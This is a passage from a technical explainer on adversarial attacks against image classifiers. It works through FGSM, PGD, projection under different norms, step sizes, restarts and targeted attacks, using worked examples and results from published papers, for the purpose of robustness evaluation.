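w·δ = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows with n. If the average weight is 1 and ε is 0.01, the score moves by 0.04 with four inputs and by about 31 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

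Random noise doesn't accumulate in this way because most of it cancels. With 3,072 weights all equal to 1, FGSM moves the score by 3,072ε. If each value instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. The noise raises the true class's score half the time. This helps explain why random noise did so little harm in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments.

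Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear that a perturbation designed for a linear model should also make them misclassify inputs. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even networks built from S-shaped sigmoid units work best when the units stay in the nearly straight middle part of their range.

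Goodfellow and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets by moving an MNIST digit steadily along its FGSM direction. The logits changed in visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that the direction matters more than the exact point. To a first approximation, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one can cause an error.

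### Early results with FGSM

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. At ε = 0.007 on the network's own input scale, FGSM made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel it. *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial by Inkawhich, recounts that the label was "gibbon", although the picture still clearly shows a panda.

One picture proves little, so the error rates on full test sets matter more. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these:

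| Model | Data and scale | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

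A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so a maxout network is piecewise linear. An RBF unit responds only near one stored point, and its response fades with distance. The RBF network was the least linear of the four models. It made the fewest errors under attack and had almost no confidence in those it made, which supports the linear account. But it was a weak classifier, with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean digits. When the researchers tried deeper models with similar units, every model that resisted the attack had high training error. They concluded that there is a tradeoff between ease of training and resistance to attack.

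"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether the errors are specific to individual networks, in which case averaging several networks would remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, still misclassified 91.1% of digits when FGSM attacked the whole ensemble.

On ImageNet the attack was less effective, and raising ε from 2 to 32 (out of 255) hardly helped. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives a top-1 error (the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong) of about 63% to 69% over that range. In the paper on physical attacks, the same team plotted accuracy against ε for Inception v3, a later Google network, on all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy fell by half at ε = 2, stayed roughly level up to 32 and then declined to almost zero at 128. Another Inception v3 network, tested partway through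 training, had a clean accuracy of 76.8%, which FGSM cut to 40.7% at ε = 2 and 36.7% at ε = 16.

Making the budget eight times larger therefore gained the attacker four percentage points. If the loss had kept rising linearly, the larger step should have fooled the networks on nearly every image where the smaller one had failed. The loss on these networks is evidently close to linear only over a short distance, and a longer step can overshoot.

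All of these figures come from models that date from around 2013 to 2016 and were not trained to withstand an attack. The results show that one gradient is often enough to fool a model with ordinary training, but they don't measure how well FGSM works against a current or hardened model.

### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are linear enough over short distances that a single gradient can be used to find an error. They also made a separate claim that linearity in high dimensions is sufficient to explain why adversarial examples exist, and most of the later criticism concerns this second claim.

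Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the formula εmn ignores the original score w·x. This score grows along with the shift w·δ as inputs are added, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear SVM had the same 2.7% error at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of digits required an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra inputs gave the attacker no advantage.

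They also built a linear problem that has thousands of inputs but no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learns to ignore the left half and give all 5,000 pixels on the right the same weight. FGSM can make all 5,000 changes add up, but it must move each of those pixels by 0.5 to reach the boundary. That turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't name the class either.

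Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the formula differently, by accounting for the size of the weights. Designers usually give units with more inputs smaller random starting weights, so that their output stays about the same size. A typical weight in a unit with n inputs is then proportional to 1/√n, and the shift grows as n × 1/√n, or √n. Going from the 784 values of an MNIST digit to the 150,528 of an ImageNet picture would multiply the shift by about 14, not 192. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth occurs in untrained networks across a wide range of architectures. In their experiments, it persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple).

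The two criticisms reach different results, no growth relative to the score in one and √n growth in the other, because the weights line up with the images differently in each. In the black-and-white problem, the useful weights all have the same sign and the pixels they multiply rise and fall together, so the score grows as fast as the shift. With random weights, most of the score cancels, while the effects of the attacker's perturbation still add up. More inputs therefore help an attacker to the extent that the weights don't match the large, visible structure of the images.

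Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns how weights become mismatched. Natural images occupy a thin region of image space, roughly a curved sheet. A class boundary has to separate the classes on the sheet, but it also extends beyond the sheet, where it can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose images have two values, a and b, and b is always 0 in the data. A classifier that scores a and one that scores a + 100b give every natural image the same label, but an attacker who changes b by 0.01 shifts the second classifier's score by 1.

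This tilting barely reduces accuracy when the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. In one calculation where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 changes the labels of only 0.2% of images.

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. They trained SVMs on MNIST with different amounts of regularisation and measured the angle between each one and a simple reference classifier, which puts the boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. With strong regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees, and fooling the model took a visible change that looked like a faint 3 or 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, the model overfitted, and the perturbations became fine-grained and barely visible, like those that fool GoogLeNet.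 From this resemblance, they guessed that deep networks have the same fault. They did not demonstrate this and admitted they didn't know how to regularise a deep network well enough to find out.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give strong evidence against overfitting as the whole story. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

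useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. They hypothesize that ordinary datasets contain features that are useful but not robust. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns these features along with the rest, and an attacker then reverses them.

In its main experiment, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training.

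A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that faint traces of robust features may have leaked into the perturbations. It always pairs the same true class with the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what a person can see in the image would consistently give the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7% on real photographs. Perturbations that exploited only the accidents of one overfitted network could not have taught another network anything about those photographs.

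Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linear account, but note that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Even so, I think many small changes aligned with a single gradient do add up to an error. Linearity can't explain why a trained network's gradient has so much weight in patterns that people don't notice. The best-supported explanation so far, though incomplete, is that the network relies on features that are useful but fragile.

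*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, and cited some built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing that generalises.

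In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to measure how common each kind is. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output on the clean and perturbed images. If that output changes about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, they conclude that the attack altered features of the data. If it barely changes, they call the example a bug specific to the attacked network.

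In a 100-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successes at small budgets, while altered features dominated at larger ones. The bugs were also fragile. After the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial images at ε = 16/255 kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time, but images designed not to fool the other copies went back to their original label in about 86% of cases. The method assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same features, so it would count a feature that only one copy had learned as a bug.

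## What do repeated steps and projection add?

FGSM computes one gradient at the clean image and uses it to move the whole distance ε. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes a short step, computes a new gradient at the point it has reached, and repeats. The new gradients let the attack stop where a full step would overshoot and turn where the loss surface bends. Several short steps can add up to more than ε, so the attack projects the image back into the allowed region after each one.

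### The algorithm line by line

An untargeted L∞ attack needs an image x with pixels from 0 to 1, its true label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. One run goes like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each value by α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
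4. Project: return any value that is now more than ε from its clean value to exactly ε away.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Keep a copy of the point if it is the best so far. A misclassified point beats a correctly classified one, and otherwise the higher loss wins.
7. Go back to line 2 until the steps run out, then output the best point.

Lines 2 to 5 fit in one formula, where gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ and Π stands for the projection and the clip together:

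xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

After line 1, nothing in the run is random, so an attacker who wants another attempt has to restart from a new random point and then keep the best result from all the runs.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point of the run rather than the best one, even if an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one didn't. When they reran a published evaluation of a defence with a very jagged loss surface, PGD discarded a successful point in this way on 23% of the images.

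Like FGSM, line 3 ignores the size of the gradient, so small gradients don't shorten the step. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. Using raw gradients can make the attack fail. Pintor and colleagues repeated an evaluation of a defence. With the original 50 steps and raw gradients, which were very small, the defence classified 77% of the attacked images correctly. With 100 steps and normalised gradients, the figure fell to 1%.

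### Projection under each norm

Projection replaces a perturbation that is too large with the nearest one that the budget allows. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which documents an IBM software library, define "nearest" by Euclidean distance, whichever norm sets the budget. For L∞ and L2 this gives two simple rules:

L∞: clip each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε

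L2: multiply δ by min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

For a perturbation of two pixel values, δ = (0.3, 0.4), and a budget of 0.25, the L∞ rule clips both values to 0.25. Under L2, the perturbation has length 0.5, twice the budget, so the rule rescales it by half to (0.15, 0.2). Rescaling keeps the perturbation's direction, which clipping can change.

An L2 attack usually also replaces the sign step with a step of length α along the gradient, for the reason given in the last section. But *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) defines PGD with the sign step for both norms and changes only the projection.

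The L1 projection shrinks every change by the same amount, chosen to bring their total size down to ε. Any change smaller than that amount becomes zero. With a budget of 0.6, for example, the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0).

The valid pixel range complicates L1 attacks more than attacks under the other norms because the usual L1 budget is much larger. *Mind the box* (2021) uses an L1 budget of 12, while the usual L2 budget is 0.5. If only the L1 limit applied, the best step against a linear loss would use the whole budget on one pixel value, as in the four-pixel example. But a value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so the attacker must spread a budget of 12 over at least 12 values to use all of it.

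Projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the pixel range always gives an allowed image, but can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels have clean values of 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a step has produced the perturbation (0.5, 0.3). The L1 projection gives (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can only rise by 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses only half the budget. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it. *Mind the box* therefore projects onto the overlap of the L1 ball and the pixel range in one operation.

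### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on SVMs and neural networks already combined small gradient steps with projection. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues arrived at a similar procedure by repeating FGSM, which they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image, and each iteration changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, then applies the clipping rule described earlier.

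"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This rule of thumb was meant to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. On ImageNet, the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM did at budgets below 48, and its finer perturbations did not destroy the picture. It did not improve at larger budgets.

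Mądry and colleagues added the random start in 2017 and treated the attack as a general method for maximising the loss over any set of allowed perturbations. Under an L∞ limit, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start, and Nicolae and colleagues implement the basic iterative method as PGD without it.

The word "descent" is confusing for an attack that climbs the loss. It comes from optimisation, where the standard problem is to minimise a function. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, and a descent step on −L is

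x − α · ∂(−L)/∂x = x + α · ∂L/∂x

so Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

### Overshooting and turning

A made-up two-class example shows what the extra gradients do. Let u be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, and suppose that the margin is

m(u) = 0.5 − 20u + 160u²

The label is wrong when the margin m is below zero, and lowering m always raises the loss. At the clean image, m is 0.5 and falls at a rate of 20. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers m to −0.1 and succeeds. With ε = 0.1, it steps past the minimum at u = 0.0625 to a point where m has risen back to 0.1, so the attack fails despite having twice the budget.

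The table follows PGD with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02. It starts at the clean image to keep the numbers simple.

| Step | u | Margin | Slope of the margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | −20 | forward |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.164 | −13.6 | forward |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.044 | −7.2 | forward |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.124 | −0.8 | forward |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.076 | 5.6 | back |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.124 | −0.8 | forward |

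PGD fools the model at the second step, then alternates between 0.06 and 0.08. Because the step length is fixed, the attack can't settle at 0.0625, but it comes close and keeps the better of the two points.

With ε = 0.05, the third step would reach 0.06, and projection moves it back to 0.05. The slope there still points forward, so every later step also ends at 0.05. FGSM reached the same point in one step, so PGD's extra steps don't improve the attack here.

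An attacker could also fix the overshoot by trying several shorter FGSM steps along the same line, an option that Nicolae and colleagues include in their library. This doesn't help if the useful direction changes on the way. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, with ε = 0.1 and a margin of

0.3 − 4a − b + 30ab

At the clean image, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the same amount. But the margin never falls below 0.09 along that line, so FGSM fails at every step length.

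PGD with α = 0.025 also begins by raising both pixels. After two steps, a has reached 0.05 and the 30ab term makes the margin increase with b, so the attack starts lowering b while still raising a. After four steps it reaches a = 0.1 and b = 0, where the margin is −0.1. After eight steps it reaches a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, where the margin is −0.3, the lowest in the allowed region.

Real networks have this kind of curvature too. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the clean image was negative. Under FGSM's linear approximation, such perturbations would lower the loss, so no step in the FGSM direction would lead to them. They also found that perturbations matched the clean image's gradient less closely as the budget grew.

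### Step size

PGD can use its whole budget only if its steps are long enough in total. From the clean image, the number of steps times the step size α must be at least ε. From a random start, the product should be nearer 2ε, because a pixel value may start at one edge of its allowed range and need to reach the other. These are minimums, since an attack that changes direction needs a greater total distance.

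Steps can also be too long. If α equals ε in the one-direction example with ε = 0.1, PGD jumps from 0 to 0.1, where the slope is reversed, so the next step returns it to 0. It keeps alternating between these two points and never lands on the misclassified points in between.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how PGD can look weaker than FGSM when its steps are too short. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that separates malicious network traffic from benign. Its inputs were features such as packet counts, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The researchers had earlier found that the network kept more accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, which is odd because PGD is a refinement of FGSM. They then tested PGD with five step sizes, taking ten steps each time, and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

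| Attack | Average accuracy | Furthest ten steps can go |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.3% | |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 77.6% | 0.05 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 76.1% | 0.1 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 72.4% | 0.2 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 67.9% | 0.5 |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 67.4% | 1.0 |

PGD outperforms FGSM once its ten steps are large enough to cover the largest budget. With the original step size of 0.01, PGD could change a feature by at most 0.1, so it left two thirds of a 0.3 budget unused, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget.

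Rajhans and Khawarev are wrong to blame the effect partly on projection. They say it stops PGD from reaching the edge at small budgets, but projection leaves an overshooting value exactly on the edge. They also call the effect specific to rescaled tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

The proposed remedy is to set the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps. PGD can then reach the edge from the clean input only if every step goes in the same direction, in which case it ends exactly where FGSM does. A step two or three times as long lets PGD change direction and still reach the edge, and those changes of direction are what make it useful. The results come from single runs on one small network, but the explanation depends mostly on how far the steps can reach, which anyone can calculate before running the attack.

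Some later versions of PGD adjust the step size during the attack, and others add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

### Number of steps, restarts and cost

The number of steps can determine whether a defence appears to work. Pintor and colleagues re-examined an ensemble of networks that its designers had tested with 10 steps of PGD. The ensemble correctly classified 48% of attacked images after 10 steps and none after 100.

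As a simple test of whether an attack has run long enough, they suggest plotting the best loss found so far after each step and checking how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If it was 1% or more, the attack was still making progress and needs more steps or longer ones. An attack that passes the test may still have missed the best perturbation by stopping at a poor local maximum of the loss.

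Restarts address that problem because each new attempt can reach a different local maximum. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD ten times, with five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10. It adds a one-step perturbation as an eleventh candidate and keeps whichever lowers the margin most, so the result can't be worse than a single step.

In that paper, ranking models by a measure computed from the PGD perturbations gave almost the same order with one restart as with five (rank correlation above 0.97). One restart may therefore be enough to compare models. It can still overstate every model's accuracy without changing their order, if the attack is slightly too weak on all of them.

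Each step of PGD needs one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The number of gradients per image is therefore the number of steps times the number of restarts. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, PGD needs 2,000 gradients per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 MNIST test images, while FGSM needs 10,000 for the same set. An evaluator who only wants the accuracy can stop working on an image as soon as one run fools the model. This saves most of the computation on an undefended model and much less on a robust one.

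### What the extra work bought on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues measured the benefit on an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples to make it robust. The budget was 0.3 and the step size was 0.01.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
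| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and the longest version of PGD lowered it by 9.5. An evaluation with FGSM alone would have missed about two thirds of the errors that the longest attack found.

Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with one restart and 1.1 with twenty. Going from one restart to twenty lowered it by 2.8 points with 40 steps, but multiplied the computation by 20, compared with 2.5 for the extra steps. Accuracy was still falling by the end of the table, so 89.3% is an upper limit on the network's robustness, and a longer attack might have lowered it further.

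PGD adds much less to FGSM when the network is undefended. With ordinary training, the same network design was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under FGSM, so even a perfect attack could have lowered accuracy by only another 6.4 points.

### Many peaks of similar height

Each run of PGD climbs only to a nearby peak of the loss, so if the peaks varied widely in height, the result would depend mostly on where the run started. Mądry and colleagues checked how much the peaks varied by running PGD from many random starting points around the same images, on networks with ordinary training and on networks trained against PGD.

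"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, until the loss levelled off. The final losses for any one image and network clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. The final losses were far lower on the networks trained against PGD.

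The runs found different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the L∞ box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, with high loss between them.

Mądry and colleagues compare this with training. Researchers commonly believe that a network's training loss also has many separate low points with similar values, which would explain why gradient descent trains networks well without finding the lowest one. PGD would work for the same reason, since almost any peak is nearly as high as the highest.

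### The strongest first-order attack?

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD is, in effect, the strongest first-order attack. A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input but not the curvature of the loss. They expect that no such attack will find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all. They compare this standard to the one in cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it, even if one with unlimited time could.

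The 100,000 restarts are good evidence that higher peaks are hard to reach from a random start. If more than 3 in 100,000 starting points around an image had led to a much higher peak, the experiment would have had about a 95% chance of finding one. But it provides little evidence about rarer peaks, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated ones may exist. An attacker might reach one from a better starting point, such as a perturbation that had already fooled a similar model.

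Tightly clustered final losses are not enough to show that the attack has found the worst case, because all the runs used the same algorithm and loss. If a network's gradients pointed the wrong way, all 100,000 runs would fail, and their final losses might cluster just as tightly.

Attack runs that end at nearly the same loss can still produce different labels, because they can land on opposite sides of the decision boundary. This may be why twenty restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 points even though the loss peaks around each image were similar.

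In the same MNIST experiment, a targeted version of the attack with 40 steps and one restart reduced accuracy to 92.7%, while the untargeted version reduced it to 93.2%. This half-point gap shows that standard PGD isn't always the best first-order attack for a given amount of computation, though it doesn't refute a conjecture about much higher peaks.

There is good evidence for using PGD with enough steps and several restarts as a default attack. The conjecture goes further by claiming that if PGD fails, every attack of the same type will fail too. A handful of images from two small datasets is not enough evidence to support that claim for networks in general.

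### What happens during a run

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD to see whether its path reveals more than the final accuracy. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and trained three copies of one small network. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two trained partly on PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4, and the accuracy figures count an image as correct only if the network still classified it correctly after each of three restarts.

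| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then followed single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images for each network. With ordinary training, the label typically changed at the first step. For the two hardened networks, the average loss rose slowly along similar curves, to 0.388 and 0.440. Because their accuracy at ε = 0.2 nevertheless differed by 60 points, Durgule concludes that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness.

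The comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks were 73.0% and 75.3% accurate, so their similar losses are unsurprising. The study does show that we can't tell from a run at one budget how a network will behave at twice that budget.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better. For the network trained at 0.1, failures were scattered over the run, while for the one trained at 0.2, many images survived to the end. The difference can't be very large at this budget, because the accuracy figures imply that roughly 85% and 89%, respectively, of the images each network got right also survived the attack with three restarts.

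The direction of the gradients differed much more. Durgule measured the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. On the second network, a gradient poorly predicted the next one even after a step of only 0.025, so attacking it with a single long step is much riskier.

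## How does a targeted attack differ from an untargeted one?

An untargeted attack moves an image away from its true label, and a targeted attack moves it towards a label that the attacker has chosen. The two update rules differ only in the sign of the gradient step and the label used to compute the loss. A targeted attack usually needs a larger perturbation, but it can uncover errors that an untargeted attack misses.

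### The two updates

If y is the true label and t the target, the one-step rules are

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L(x, y)/∂x)

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∂L(x, t)/∂x)

The signs are opposite because an untargeted attack raises a loss, while a targeted attack lowers one. Since L(x, t) is −ln p(t), lowering it raises the target's probability. Replacing ε with the step size α turns either rule into the gradient step of PGD.

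The targeted rule doesn't contain the true label, so the attacker only needs to know enough to avoid choosing it as the target.

With two classes, both rules give the same step, because any probability that the true class loses goes to the other class. With more classes, they usually differ. Raising the loss for the true class, "cat", mostly shifts probability to the classes that were already the next most likely, while lowering the loss for the target class, "truck", makes truck more likely, however unlikely it was at the start.

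The target label t is a wrong label for the image, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The reverse doesn't hold, because a targeted attack may miss t and still make the classifier choose another wrong label.

### Forcing the answer "truck"

For the grey image, the made-up four-pixel classifier's logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Its weights are (3, 3, 3, −3) for cat, (1, 4, 0, −1) for dog and all zero for truck. An untargeted attack can change the prediction only if ε is above 0.125, and the prediction then changes from cat to dog.

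To get "truck" instead, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for "truck", which is about (2.38, 3.15, 2.12, −2.38), and moves against it. This darkens the first three pixels and brightens the fourth. The untargeted step brightened the second pixel because that raises the score for "dog" relative to "cat". The targeted step darkens it because a bright second pixel favors both "dog" and "cat" over "truck".

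The attacker cannot change the truck logit, which stays at 0, so the classifier can predict truck only if the cat and dog logits both fall below zero. A perturbation of size ε lowers the cat logit by 12ε and the dog logit by 6ε.

| ε | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | cat |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | cat |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | dog |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | dog |
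| 0.35 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0 | truck |

Truck passes cat at ε = 0.25 but doesn't pass dog until 0.333. Between 0.167 and 0.333, the attack succeeds only by the untargeted criterion. At 0.15 it fails by both criteria, although an untargeted attack with the same budget would have worked.

The general rule for a linear model follows from the dual norms used for FGSM. Under an L∞ limit, and ignoring the pixel range, the attacker can put class t ahead of class j once ε exceeds

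(zⱼ − zₜ) / ‖wⱼ − wₜ‖₁

where z stands for the clean logits and w for the weights. An untargeted attacker needs only one wrong class to pass the true one, so the smallest such ratio against the true class is enough. A targeted attacker has to pass every other class and needs at least the largest of the target's ratios. For truck, these are 3/12 against cat and 2/6 against dog.

The largest ratio is exactly enough for truck because the same perturbation works best against both rivals. Often a perturbation that lowers one rival's logit relative to the target's raises another's, and the target then needs a larger budget or can't be reached at any budget. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, u is its value minus 0.5, and three classes have logits u, −u and −0.1. The third class has a higher logit than the first only when u is below −0.1, and a higher logit than the second only when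 u is above 0.1, so no image gets the third label.

### Choosing the target

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only cause a network to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In their paper on physical attacks, Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, so they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the clean image. This could cause a dog to be classified as an airplane. They thought untargeted attacks were sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all distinct from one another.

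The attacker can choose a wrong class at random to measure how hard a typical target is to reach. The runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit, is often an easy target but not always the easiest, because the epsilon needed depends both on the size of the logit gap and on how fast that gap shrinks as the perturbation grows. Trying every wrong class in turn takes 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

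Carlini and Wagner measure targeted attacks in three ways. The average case targets a random wrong class. The best case attacks every wrong class and reports the one that needed the least distortion, while the worst case reports the one that needed the most. The best case therefore uses targeted attacks to produce an untargeted result. They describe an ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of doing the same thing.

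Their own attacks search for the smallest change that produces the target label. The table gives the average size of that change for networks with ordinary training, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
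| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the target class every time. On MNIST, the hardest target took about twice the L2 distance of the easiest, and on ImageNet about seven times. ImageNet offers a much wider choice of targets, from closely related classes to unrelated objects. The ImageNet ratio might be larger with a full search, since they approximated the easiest and hardest targets using 100 chosen at random.

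The best-case figure for CIFAR-10 is probably too low, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already gets wrong needs no change. If a fifth of the images counted as zero, the average for the rest would be about 0.21.

Carlini and Wagner also write that flipping the lowest bit of every pixel value is enough to give an ImageNet picture any label. Their averages support this only for the easiest target, which needs a change of 0.004, or about one step out of 255. A harder target needs 0.01, which is between two and three steps.

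FGSM is poor at reaching a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner let it use any ε and searched for the smallest one that worked. With a random target, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. The iterative version succeeded on at least 99% of images in all three datasets. A single gradient gives a direction that raises the target's score relative to the true class's, but a long step in that direction may give some other class the highest score.

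A strong targeted attack can start from a blank image. Carlini and Wagner altered completely black and completely white images to make their MNIST network classify them as each of the ten digits, though a person couldn't recognise any of the digits in the altered images.

### A targeted attack that caused more errors

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues attacked normally trained Inception v3 networks and measured their top-1 accuracy. Accuracy on unmodified images was about 78%. The epsilon budgets are given in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

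| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps, away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
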